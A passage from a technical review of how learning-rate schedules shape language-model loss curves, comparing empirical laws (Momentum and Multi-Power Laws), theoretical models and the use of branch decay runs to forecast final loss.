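Between steps 500 and 3,000, this adds about 0.015 nats. A mixture of many fast and slow exponentials can add up to a power law, as in the kernel Swersky and colleagues used for whole loss curves. Luo and colleagues derived a similar formula from a simplified model of training in which some directions settle much faster than others.

They then varied the two rates and the length of the first stage. The final size of the extra drop was roughly proportional to the size of the cut. How quickly the drop arrived depended mainly on the new rate, and the length of the first stage hardly mattered. A run with eight successive cuts, 90 steps apart, showed the same pattern after each one.

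### The Multi-Power Law

Any falling schedule is a series of cuts, most of them tiny. Luo and colleagues assumed that each cut produces its own drop and that the drops add up, which gives the Multi-Power Law:

L(t) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−a) − B × Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × G(ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ)

G(x) = 1 − (1 + Cx)^(−β)

The sum runs over all steps k from the end of the warmup to the current step t, and S₁ includes the warmup. Sₖ is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t. G is the fraction of the loss drop from the learning-rate cut at step k that has occurred by step t. It rises from near 0 toward 1, and the exponent γ makes the speed of this rise depend on the new learning rate. If the learning rate reaches zero, Sₖ stops growing, and so does the predicted drop. The seven fitted parameters are L₀, A, a, B, C, β and γ.

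For a model with 400 million weights, B was 614. Decaying the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 could therefore lower the loss by at most 614 × 0.00027, or about 0.17 nats. The actual reduction is smaller, because much of the drop from the last learning-rate cuts would come only after training stops.

Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three runs at each model size: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps, and a 16,000-step run whose rate fell to 30% of its peak halfway through. They tested it on six others. Two were constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps, two were constant-then-decay runs of 24,000, and two had a single cut, to 10% or 60% of the peak. The peak rate was 0.0003 throughout. They fitted the Momentum Law as well, choosing the best of five memory factors on the training curves:

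| Weights | Mean absolute error, Momentum Law (nats) | Mean absolute error, Multi-Power Law (nats) | Worst error, Momentum Law (%) | Worst error, Multi-Power Law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The Multi-Power Law is more accurate than the Momentum Law at every model size, but the margins are small. For the smallest model, the two laws' mean errors differ by 0.0008 nats, which is close to the standard deviation of the final loss across three runs that differed only in random seed (0.0007 nats). The margin is clearer for the larger models and during linear learning-rate decay, where the Momentum Law predicts the wrong curvature for the loss curve.

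Including a term for learning-rate decay matters far more than the term's exact form. Without one, the mean error for the 25-million-weight model was 0.0378 nats. Subtracting a multiple of the fall in the learning rate, with no lag, reduced the error to 0.0077, which achieves nearly nine tenths of the improvement from 0.0378 to 0.0039.

Fitting whole loss curves also takes less compute than fitting only end points. Luo and colleagues predicted the final loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 steps on a cosine schedule by fitting the Multi-Power Law to two 24,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. The prediction was off by 0.007 nats. A Chinchilla-style power law fitted to the end points of six cosine runs was off by 0.024 nats and took 4.8 times as much compute.

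### Searching for a better schedule

A formula that predicts the final loss for any learning-rate schedule can also be used to choose a schedule. Luo and colleagues treated the learning rate at every step as a separate unknown and searched for the rates with the lowest predicted final loss, never letting the rate rise. This is a hard test of the formula, because a search over thousands of unknowns will favor schedules whose loss the formula underestimates.

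The Momentum Law fails this test. Luo and colleagues proved that the schedule with the lowest loss under this law keeps the learning rate at its peak and, if the rate drops at all, reaches zero within two steps. This happens because the formula predicts that loss will keep falling after the weights have stopped changing, as in the example with 5,000 steps at zero.

With the Multi-Power Law, the search found a schedule that holds the peak rate for most of the run and then lowers it smoothly to less than a twentieth of the peak. The fitted runs included no constant-then-decay schedule, so the formula had arrived at that shape from other evidence. During the decay, the rate follows roughly

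rate = peak × (1 − τ)^1.5

where τ goes from 0 at the start of the decay to 1 at the end. In real runs of models with 25, 100 and 400 million weights, the new schedule ended more than 0.02 nats below the cosine schedule. It also beat constant-then-decay schedules whose decay length they had tuned by trial. For a model with 1 billion weights, the average score on six benchmarks was about one point higher than with the cosine schedule.

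### What a constant rate cannot reveal

All of these forecasts used at least one run in which the learning rate had already fallen. A developer who is 20% of the way through a single constant-then-decay run has no such data. The difference ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ is zero at every step so far, so S₂ is zero and every value of C fits the observed losses equally well. Those losses can still help to estimate L₀, A and a.

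In the 60,000-step example with linear decay, the forecast of the final loss is

2.744 − 0.183 × C

Tissue and colleagues drew C from between 0.2 and 0.6 when they simulated possible training setups. As C increases over that range, the forecast falls from 2.71 to 2.63 nats, but the loss curve for the first 48,000 steps stays the same. Those steps also can't determine four of the Multi-Power Law's parameters, B, C, β and γ, because every learning-rate cut in its sum is zero during them. Warmup changes the learning rate, but the loss is erratic at that stage, and neither formula uses warmup to estimate the effect of a decay.

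The start of a cosine run is not much more useful. With the fitted values from the worked example, the decay term of a 60,000-step cosine run is still below 0.007 nats at step 12,000, compared with 0.082 at the end. Noise in the loss, or a small error in the progress term, could easily hide an effect of that size.

The missing numbers must come from a run in which the learning rate decays, either a short separate run or a short branch from a checkpoint. The constant part of the main run can provide one of the fitted curves without extra computing. In the 128,000-step forecast by Luo and colleagues, the other curve took 24,000 steps, so a developer whose main run is a constant-then-decay run of 128,000 steps could fit the law with about 19% more computing.

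Borrowing C from an earlier project takes less compute but makes the forecast less certain. Tissue and colleagues fitted C values of 0.347, 0.411 and 0.458 in three setups with the same peak rate and memory factor. In the 60,000-step example, these values give final losses of 2.680, 2.669 and 2.660 nats. The forecasts differ by up to 0.02 nats, about four times the average error Tissue and colleagues reported when the fitted runs came from the same setup as the predicted run.

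### Moving the decay term to a different setup

Tissue and colleagues state their law for a fixed model size, batch size, peak learning rate, warmup, training data and validation data. Luo and colleagues found that their formula also fits runs with other batch sizes and peak rates, but only after they refitted its constants. Even then, its accuracy declines somewhat as the peak rate rises.

The memory factor may also need to change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the Momentum Law to constant-then-decay runs and used it to predict the loss curves of cosine runs. For a model with 100 million weights, the average error was 2.25% with a memory factor of 0.999 and 0.20% with 0.99. At a loss of 3 nats, a 2.25% error is nearly 0.07 nats, as much as the whole gain from decay in the 60,000-step example.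 For a model with 500 million weights, the errors were similar, at 0.42% with 0.999 and 0.38% with 0.99.

Wang and colleagues replaced the memory with a running average like the one in the Adam optimizer. Tissue and colleagues had tried something similar and reported that the fits were "a mess", but in the newer tests it worked about as well as a memory factor of 0.99, without a search for the right factor. Wang and colleagues also found that, once the batch was large enough, loss curves for different batch sizes nearly coincided when plotted against steps. This makes it easier to use a fit from one large batch size at another.

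The training data can also change how much the loss drops as the learning rate decays. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds the S₂ term, with a memory factor of 0.996, to a law for models trained on text and captioned images. The term's coefficient depends on the share of each kind of data. Decay also lowers the loss on text more in larger models, while it lowers the loss on captions by the same amount at every model size.

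Other papers relax further conditions. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the Multi-Power Law to runs with Muon, a newer optimizer, by replacing the scheduled learning rate with an effective rate for one group of weights. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) proposes a law in which the best peak learning rate changes with model size and run length, but the law predicts only the final loss. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss when both the learning rate and the batch size change during training. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, but a neural network's loss is not.

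A simpler correction might be easier to transfer. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) takes the loss from a run at a constant learning rate and adjusts it by the change in the rate times a measure of gradient noise. The correction has one fitted number, and a value of 0.21 worked across model sizes, schedules and run lengths. If the noise explains why C differs between setups, measuring it could reduce the need to refit. These experiments used small images, so the value may not hold for text.

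The largest recent comparison for ordinary language models makes a single transferable number seem less likely. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens. They varied the peak learning rate and the batch size, and decayed the learning rate over the last 20% of each run. The drop in loss during the decay was larger with higher peak rates, smaller batches and bigger models, and it tended to grow with run length.

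The Momentum Law accounts for some of this. S₂ is proportional to the peak rate, so a higher peak gives a larger drop even if C stays the same. A longer decay also gives the drop more time to occur. In the worked example, S₂ rises from 0.151 to 0.183 when the run and its decay are three times as long. But S₂ can't exceed 0.2 at that peak rate, so it adds little further growth to the drop in very long runs. Tissue and colleagues had also seen larger drops in bigger models and offered a version of the law that multiplies the decay term by a power of the model size. Neither version includes the batch size.

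These results conflict with *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, which found a nearly constant 2.45% gain and no shift in the best settings. In the runs by Ajroldi and colleagues, the peak learning rate that was best after decay was up to about four times the one that was best before it. Before decay, the lowest rate they tried always looked best, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' work on short-horizon bias. The two studies may disagree because they trained different kinds of models, but the evidence from OpenEuroLLM is more direct for a model that predicts the next token. Ajroldi and colleagues leave open how to predict the drop in loss without running the decay. Their decay runs used about 78.6% of the study's compute.

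## Why lowering the learning rate lowers the loss

Tissue and colleagues and Luo and colleagues built their formulas mainly from observed loss curves, so the formulas don't explain why the loss falls with the learning rate or when they might stop working. Several theories start instead from a simplified model of training. Most of them, like the model by Wu and colleagues, split the loss above its floor into two parts. One part remains because the weights still have progress to make in directions of low curvature. The other comes from the noise of random batches in directions of high curvature, and lowering the learning rate mostly removes this part.

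### Noise in a single direction

Suppose a model has one weight. Let w be its distance from the best value, and let the loss be ½hw², where h is the curvature. The true gradient is hw, but each step uses a random batch, so the measured gradient is hw + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². With learning rate η, one step gives

w_new = w − η(hw + ξ) = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

Squaring both sides and averaging over the noise gives

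E[w_new²] = (1 − ηh)² E[w²] + η²σ²

The cross term vanishes because ξ averages zero and doesn't depend on w. Each step shrinks the old squared distance and adds some new noise. If ηh is below 2, the two effects eventually balance at

E[w²] = ησ² / [h(2 − ηh)]

Multiplying by h/2 gives the steady noise loss:

ησ² / [2(2 − ηh)] ≈ ησ²/4 when ηh is small

The noise loss is therefore nearly proportional to the learning rate. With h = 1, σ² = 1 and a rate of 0.1, it is 0.0263. Halving the rate to 0.05 gradually lowers it to 0.0128. Each step at the new rate multiplies the excess over 0.0128 by 0.95², or about 0.90, so 36% of the excess is left after ten steps and 5% after thirty. The real loss curves lag behind the learning rate in a similar way.

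Doubling the batch size halves σ², which lowers the steady noise loss as much as halving the rate does, without shrinking the steps. The correction in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* has the same form as this noise loss. If the rate drops straight to zero, the factor (1 − ηh)² becomes 1, so the weight stops moving and keeps its old noise. The Multi-Power Law predicts this case correctly, unlike the Momentum Law.

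### Steep and shallow directions

Without noise, K steps multiply the loss in a direction by (1 − ηh)^(2K), which is close to e^(−2hηK). For a given h, this factor depends only on ηK, the summed learning rate, which is why progress is measured by S₁ instead of by steps.

A small example shows how the two parts compete. Take ten steep directions like the one above, each with h = 1 and σ² = 1, and one shallow direction with h = 0.001, no noise and a starting loss of 1. After 10,000 steps, the losses are:

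| Learning rate | Shallow direction | Noise in the steep directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.135 | 0.263 | 0.398 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.819 | 0.025 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 for 9,000 steps, then 0.01 | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.187 |

In the last run, the loss is 0.428 just before the cut at step 9,000 and then falls by 0.241. Nearly all of that fall comes from the reduction in noise, and most of it happens within 200 steps. Progress along the shallow direction lowers the loss by only 0.003 in the 1,000 steps after the cut. Yet the run ends with a much lower loss than the one that used the low rate throughout, because it had already made progress along the shallow direction that was masked by the noise. The low-rate run would have a lower loss than the high-rate one for about the first 1,600 steps, which is the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described.

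### The functional scaling law

A language model's loss surface has a huge number of directions with very different curvatures. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* extends the calculation to many directions and to any learning-rate schedule. In kernel regression, the model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and training changes only the weights. The loss is the squared error, so its surface is a quadratic bowl that keeps its shape throughout training. The labels contain random noise of variance σ² that no model can predict.

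The theory also assumes that each batch is new, that the learning rate is small, and that two quantities follow power laws. The curvature in direction j is j^(−β), with β above 1. The part of the target that lies in direction j shrinks as a power of j too, at a speed set by a number s, and a larger s makes the task easier. For a model with M features, the expected loss is then

loss − σ²/2 ≍ M^(−sβ) + (1 + t)^(−s) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z) [(1 + z)^(−s) + σ²] γ(z) dz

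K(u) = (1 + u)^(−(2 − 1/β))

The sign ≍ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors, which a forecaster must still fit. This version holds for hard tasks, with s at most 1 − 1/β, and related theorems cover easier ones. The variable t is the summed learning rate, which the paper calls "intrinsic time".

The term M^(−sβ) is the error from having too few features, and (1 + t)^(−s) is the error from signal the model has yet to learn. The second error shrinks exponentially in each direction, as in the one-weight example, but its sum over all directions shrinks as a power law because their curvatures follow a power law. This gives a reason to expect the term A × S₁^(−a) in both empirical formulas.

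The convolution integral adds up the noise that remains from earlier training. At intrinsic time z, training adds noise in proportion to γ(z), the learning rate divided by the batch size. The amount also depends on the current error and the label noise. The forgetting kernel, K, gives the share of that noise still present at time t. If β is 2, noise added 3 units of intrinsic time ago contributes an eighth as much as new noise, and noise added 99 units ago contributes a thousandth.

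However, noise accumulates over a long stretch at a constant learning rate, and after a cut, the total noise from before it falls only as (1 + x)^(−(1 − 1/β)), where x is the intrinsic time since the cut. With β = 2, half of that noise is left after 3 units of intrinsic time and a tenth after 99. This slow decay matches the measurements of Luo and colleagues, who found that the drop in loss kept growing for thousands of steps after a single cut. Their fitted exponent of 0.15 would correspond to a β of about 1.18.

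Integrating by parts also turns the noise integral into a sum over all the cuts in the learning rate. With a few approximations, this gives a formula with seven fitted numbers that is nearly the same as the Multi-Power Law. Its main addition is a factor that gives more weight to early cuts, because the model's larger errors early in training make the gradients noisier. It lacks the Multi-Power Law's adjustment for the new learning rate after each cut.

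The theory also predicts how much more extra data helps when the learning rate decays. On a hard task, the reducible loss falls as D^(−s/(s+1)) with the best constant rate for each run length, and as D^(−s) with a constant-then-decay schedule, where D is the amount of data. If s is 0.5, a hundred times more data cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 4.6 with a constant rate and 10 with decay. A scaling law fitted only to runs without decay would then underestimate the value of longer training. On hard tasks, the decay also needs a smaller share of the run as D grows.

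### Tests on language models

For its main tests, *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* trained models with 400 million and 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. It fitted the seven-number formula to runs whose learning rate fell by a factor of √10 at 80% of the run and again at 90%. In the paper's plots, the fitted formula's predictions for cosine and constant-then-decay runs follow the real loss curves closely. Further tests included models as small as 100 million weights, a different architecture and a mixture-of-experts model.

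The fitted formula was also good enough to design schedules. For a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion weights, the search again produced a long constant phase followed by a decay, this time to far below a tenth of the peak rate. This schedule reached a lower final loss than the three schedules in the main tests. For a 400-million-weight model, a schedule designed the same way beat constant-then-decay schedules with three different decay lengths by about 0.01 nats. The shape of the decay seems to matter more than its end point, since extending an ordinary decay to almost zero brought no significant gain in a test on a 100-million-weight model.

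These tests fit the formula to runs with one learning-rate schedule and use it to predict the loss under another, usually at the same run length. The formula was fitted to whole runs that included learning-rate cuts, so the results do not show that it can predict the effect of a decay when fitted only to the part of a run before the decay.

### A river in a valley

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss surface as a valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently along the bottom. The valley can bend, unlike the quadratic bowl. At every point on the river, the gradient runs along the direction of lowest curvature.

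For a constant learning rate, they proved that the expected loss is roughly the height of the river where the model is, plus a "hill" part from the model bouncing between the valley's slopes. The summed learning rate determines how far the model has traveled along the river. The hill part is proportional to the learning rate, the noise variance and the number of steep directions, and during a suitable decay it falls in proportion to the learning rate. The proof requires a straight river and noise only across it, so it does not yet cover the bends that distinguish this picture from a simple quadratic.

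Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate, saved checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints were on opposite slopes of the valley. They also restarted from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and decayed the rate over the next 5 billion tokens. The loss fell steadily along the line from that checkpoint to the decayed one. Both results fit the river picture, but a noisy quadratic bowl would produce them too.

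If the model also moves along the river while the learning rate falls, a developer who wants to train longer should be able to continue from the decayed checkpoint. In models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues raised the learning rate again from such checkpoints and reached a lower validation loss than by returning to the undecayed checkpoint with the same total compute.

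They also suggest that the steep sides come from uncertain tokens. In a toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model must predict a name from a city. At the best weights, the total curvature for one city is 1 − ΣP², where P is the probability of each name. This is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. Predictable tokens therefore add little curvature and lie along the river. If real text behaves the same way, a model learns most of its predictable facts before the decay and improves its probabilities for ambiguous words during it.

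### A bound from convex optimization

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, use a theorem that makes no assumption about rivers or power laws. It requires only a convex loss and gives an upper limit on how far the last step of training can be from the best possible loss. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and G an upper limit on the typical length of the gradient. Let Sₖ be the sum of the learning rates from step k to the last step T, and Qₖ the sum of their squares. Then

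expected loss − best loss ≤ D²/(2S₁) + (G²/2) × [Q₁/S₁ + Σₖ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁)(Qₖ/Sₖ)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. A larger summed learning rate shrinks the first term, while the bracket grows with the rates themselves and depends heavily on the last steps.

For a run of 50,000 steps, with the best peak learning rate for each schedule, the limit is about 3.5 × DG/√T at a constant rate, 2.2 × DG/√T with a linear decay over the last 20% of steps, and 2.0 × DG/√T with a linear decay from the first step. In the run with the 20% decay, the limit is about 4.4 × DG/√T just before the decay starts, so it halves over the last fifth of training. Plotted over a whole run, the limit closely resembles the loss curves of real models with 210 million weights, including the steep fall at the end.

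In the theory, the steep fall appears only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero during training. Noise from random batches can keep them large, and so can sharp corners in the loss surface. Schaipp and colleagues found a similar fall in a two-dimensional problem with corners and no batch noise. Batch noise could therefore explain the fall, but the shape of a loss curve isn't enough to show that it does.

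D and G are unknown for a language model, so the bound cannot give a final loss in nats. It can still predict ratios, because D and G cancel out. For example, the best peak learning rate for a linear decay over the whole run should be about twice (e^0.7 times) the best peak rate for a decay over the last 20%. A sweep with a 124-million-parameter model matched this ratio almost exactly. The full linear decay reached a final loss of 2.9535 nats, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with the shorter decay.

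The bound can also be used to calculate how far to lower the learning rate when extending a run. Schaipp and colleagues multiplied the rate by 0.525 for a run twice the original length and by 0.375 for one four times as long. This gave a final loss around 0.01 nats lower than keeping the rate unchanged, a gain that would otherwise take about 6% or 7% more training. However, after they lowered the rate, the loss fell more slowly than the bound had suggested.

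### The noisy quadratic system

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, turn the one-weight calculation into a scaling law. For a model with N weights trained for K steps at batch size B, they add up three kinds of loss above the floor L₀:

L = L₀ + Σ_{n>N} P/n^p + Σ_{n≤N} (P/n^p)(1 − Q/n^q)^(2K) + Σ_{n≤N} Σ_{k≤K} [QR/(B n^(q+r))] (1 − Q/n^q)^(2(K−k))

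The first sum covers directions the model is too small to have, the next covers directions it has but has not finished learning, and the last covers batch noise. The seven fitted numbers are L₀, P, p, Q, q, R and r. Adding an eighth, for the size of the initial weights, improves predictions at small batch sizes, where noise makes the weights grow, which weakens each step.

Li and Maddison trained models with up to 2 billion weights on web text. They fitted the system to small runs and tested it on larger ones, the largest using about a thousand times more compute than any fitted run. When model size varied, the root mean square error of the log loss was about 4.7%, compared with 9.5% for a Chinchilla-style law. When batch size varied, it was 5.9% compared with 16.6%, partly because the Chinchilla formula doesn't include batch size.

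Li and Maddison found that the Chinchilla law did comparably well up to about 20 times more compute, and that the noisy quadratic system's advantage grew as the forecasts reached further. The Chinchilla law was more accurate on the runs used for fitting, so the noisy quadratic system's advantage does not come simply from having more adjustable parameters. At a loss of 3 nats, an error of 4.7% is 0.14 nats. A forecast with that error may be useful for planning a run a thousand times larger than any before it, but it is far too coarse for predicting the rest of a run already under way.

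The system does not use the target run's early losses, and the tested version does not include the learning-rate schedule. Li and Maddison derive a version that includes the schedule, but in their first experiments the predicted loss was more sensitive to the initial learning rate than the loss of real models was.

### What the theories add to a forecast

The quadratic theories justify the main choices in the empirical formulas. They predict that progress follows a power law in the summed learning rate, that each cut in the rate brings a delayed drop in loss, and that this drop stops growing once the rate reaches zero. They also explain part of what Ajroldi and colleagues saw in the OpenEuroLLM runs, where decaying the learning rate lowered the loss more at higher peak rates and smaller batch sizes. Decay also helped larger models more, which would fit the river-valley result if larger models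 have more steep directions.

The theories differ on how run length affects the drop in loss from the decay. At a fixed peak rate, the hill part in the river-valley theorem settles at a constant level, so waiting longer before the decay should not make the drop larger. In the functional scaling law, the noise keeps growing towards a ceiling, very slowly if β is close to 1. In the convex bound, the drop grows with the logarithm of the run length and has no ceiling, although the bound is only an upper limit on the loss and may grow when the real loss does not. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the drop tended to grow in longer runs, which is evidence against a noise level that settles early. A developer who measures the drop early in training may therefore underestimate how large it will be at the end.

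All four theories describe plain stochastic gradient descent, but nearly all the language models in these tests were trained with Adam or AdamW. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If noise dominates the gradient, the one-weight calculation then gives a noise loss of roughly ησ/4 instead of ησ²/4, so a batch four times larger would halve the noise loss instead of quartering it. Refitting the constants can hide such differences, but it also changes what the constants mean. In Li and Maddison's fits, the floor L₀ is 1.12 nats for runs with plain gradient descent and a constant rate, and 0.45 nats for runs with Adam and a cosine schedule. Both sets of runs used the same kind of model and text, so a true floor should have been the same.

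A real loss surface also changes during training. Schaipp and colleagues cite earlier work that found the curvature rising during decay, which cannot happen in a fixed quadratic bowl. They say they cannot explain why a convex theory fits networks whose loss is not convex. Sham Kakade is more optimistic about simple models. In a 2026 plenary talk, he argued that a quadratic model can reveal a great deal about pretraining (Lang, 2026, *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*).

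There is little evidence that the theories forecast a run in progress better than the empirical fits do. The practical form of the functional scaling law has as many fitted parameters as the Multi-Power Law and nearly the same shape, so any difference in accuracy is likely to be small. Fitting it also requires a run in which the learning rate decays, because at a constant rate, steady noise adds a nearly fixed amount to the loss that the fit cannot separate from the floor L₀.

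The one-weight calculation suggests another way to separate them. A developer could compare the gradients of many batches at a single checkpoint, estimate σ² in each direction and calculate the noise loss directly. For a language model trained with Adam, this would require reliable corrections for the optimizer and for noise from earlier steps that fades slowly. A short learning-rate decay from the same checkpoint measures the drop in loss without either correction.

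## Branching off a short decay during the run

At any point in a run, a developer can measure the effect of decaying the learning rate by copying the model and running the decay early on the copy. This side run is called a branch decay run, or branch. Branching works best with a constant-then-decay schedule, because decaying from any checkpoint in the constant phase completes a shorter run.

### The procedure

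Suppose the main run has held its learning rate constant for 20 billion of a planned 100 billion tokens. The developer saves a checkpoint, starts a side run from it, and lowers the learning rate to zero over the next 2 billion tokens. The developer then measures the side run's validation loss and benchmark scores, while the main run continues from the saved checkpoint at the full learning rate. The side run produces roughly the same model as a run planned for 22 billion tokens, but required only 2 billion tokens of extra training.

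The checkpoint should include the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that resetting these averages before the decay made the result slightly worse with one of the best decay shapes.

The main run could instead continue from the decayed model with the learning rate raised again. This worked well for Wen and colleagues, but Hägele and colleagues saw the loss spike and recover slowly when they did it after a cosine schedule. Returning to the undecayed checkpoint avoids this risk and leaves the main run as planned.

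### The first branched runs

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) named the warmup-stable-decay schedule in *MiniCPM*, although researchers had already used similar schedules for image models. Hu's team wanted to keep training their small language models without fixing the length of the run in advance. In tests on models with 36 million weights, they first confirmed that a cosine schedule works best when its length matches the run.

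They then trained the same model at a constant learning rate and branched off runs in which the rate decayed. In each branch, the loss fell quickly to or below that of the matching cosine run. When they returned to the checkpoint from before the decay, trained for longer and decayed the rate again, the loss also matched that of the longer cosine run.

Hägele and colleagues tested the schedule on larger models. Its best peak learning rate was about half of cosine's, so a fair comparison has to tune each schedule separately. With 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks was 46.26 with cosine and 46.20 with a linear decay over the last 20% of the run. The schedule also matched cosine's loss at 8 billion weights, but they had only enough compute to train on 12 billion tokens.

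Some benchmark scores jumped when the decay began, including those on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). Others, such as OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), showed no clear jump. A developer who tests only undecayed checkpoints would therefore underestimate the finished model on some tasks more than on others. Branching avoids this because the developer can test a decayed model.

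### How long the decay should be

Hu and colleagues started decays of different lengths from the same checkpoints. A decay over 10% of the total tokens was enough for the best result, while 2.5% was too short. In a 124-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that a decay had to take between 10% and 20% of the steps to beat a cosine schedule, and that the gains leveled off at around 20%.

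Longer runs can spend a smaller share of their steps on the decay. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of 10,000 steps, or 5%, almost matched a cosine schedule. The number of decay steps seems to matter as well as the share, as the Momentum Law would predict. With the law's memory factor of 0.999, a linear decay over 500 steps reaches only 21% of the largest possible decay term, compared with 75% over 4,000 steps. A branch that takes 10% of a very short run may therefore end before most of the drop in loss has happened.

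### The shape of the decay

The best shape that Hägele and colleagues tested, which drops quickly at first and then levels off, was

rate = peak × (1 − √x)

where x goes from 0 to 1 during the decay. The rate is down to half its peak after a quarter of the decay, whereas a linear decay takes half the decay to get there. This shape reached a lower loss than the linear one, and its lead grew in longer runs.

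Dremov and colleagues looked for the reason in a model with 210 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate for 26,400 steps, then decayed the rate to zero over another 6,600. They tried different decay shapes and repeated each one with the same data in different orders. For each shape, they averaged the weights of the resulting models and split the loss into two parts. The "variance" is how much worse the individual models are than the averaged model, and the "bias" is how much worse the averaged model is than a reference made from longer training runs.

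Decay shapes that keep the learning rate high for longer explore more of the loss surface, which gives low bias but high variance. Shapes that drop it quickly do the opposite. The square-root shape balances the two well, and a linear decay that starts with a sudden cut to 70% of the peak rate did at least as well.

The optimizer's settings mattered about as much as the decay's shape. When Dremov and colleagues lengthened AdamW's running averages during the decay, the worst shape did about as well as the best shape had with the usual settings.

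For a forecast, using the same decay in the branches and the main run matters more than finding the best one. If the branches use a linear decay and the main run ends with a square-root one, the forecast loss will be slightly too high. Anything else that changes with the decay, such as the data, also needs to match. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, the data mix and the training sequence length changed when the learning rate began to fall. The loss dropped, but the curve does not show how much of the drop came from each change.

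### What branches cost

Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, and the developer branches off a decay at 20, 40, 60 and 80 units, each using a tenth as many tokens as the run has used so far. The branches take 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, adding 20 units in total. They need not delay the main run if they use spare machines. Training four separate models to the same lengths (22, 44, 66 and 88 units) would take 220 units.

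The late branches use most of the extra compute. Branching at 5, 10 and 20 units would add 3.5 units, but branching every 5 units from 5 to 95 would add 95 and nearly double the run's compute. Branching is therefore suited to occasional measurements rather than constant monitoring.

Branching saves the most compute in scaling studies, which need results at many training lengths for each model size. Hu and colleagues trained six sizes, from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, and branched each one six times, at 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. If each decay added a tenth of the tokens so far, each size took 81 tokens per parameter in total, instead of the 231 that six separate runs would have needed.

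Hägele and colleagues ran a similar study on models of 33 to 360 million weights, with three training lengths for each. Nearly every model matched its counterpart trained with a cosine schedule. They estimated that the method reduced computation by half. Counting tokens suggests a reduction of about 40%, because decays over 20% of each length bring the total to 36 units instead of 60. They also estimated that Hoffmann and colleagues could have trained the Chinchilla models with 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³, using four lengths for each model and decays of 10%.

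Producing end points with less computing does not make extrapolation safer. Hu and colleagues concluded from their fit that the best use of a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 192 tokens per parameter, nearly ten times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. But none of their branches started later than 60 tokens per parameter, so this figure depends on the fitted curve holding far beyond the data.

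Developers of large open models have chosen to spend different amounts of extra compute on these decays. Liu and colleagues ran three decay branches from their 8.6-billion-weight model, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and kept the last as the result of the first training phase. If the two earlier decays were as long as the last, they added about 7% to the phase's training steps.

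*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) estimates that dedicated decay runs take roughly 16% of the pretraining budget, which would be about 4 trillion of the model's 25 trillion training tokens. The team averaged recent checkpoints instead.

### From several branches to a forecast

One branch gives the loss of a model finished now. To forecast the end of the planned run, the developer fits a power law through the end points of several branches:

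L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−a)

Here D is the number of tokens up to the end of each branch, including its decay. All the points come from completed schedules, so their losses are comparable. The formula has three unknowns, so fitting it requires at least three branches.

The 594-million-weight model in the experiments by Tissue and colleagues can serve as an example. Suppose it trains for 60,000 steps with a linear decay over the last 10%, and each branch also decays over its own last 10%. With the values they fitted, the Momentum Law gives these losses:

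| Step | Loss at a constant rate | Loss after a decay ending at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 2.971 | 2.957 |
| 15,000 | 2.862 | 2.830 |
| 30,000 | 2.788 | 2.737 |
| 60,000 | 2.737 | 2.672 |

Under a power law, each doubling of the run lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous doubling's reduction. In the last column, the first doubling lowers it by 0.127 nats and the second by 0.093, or 73% as much. The third should therefore lower it by 73% of 0.093, or 0.068, which gives a forecast of 2.669 nats. The formula gives 2.672. The last-value forecast at step 30,000 would be 2.788, or 0.116 too high. The three branches take 5,250 steps of decay, about 9% of the main run.

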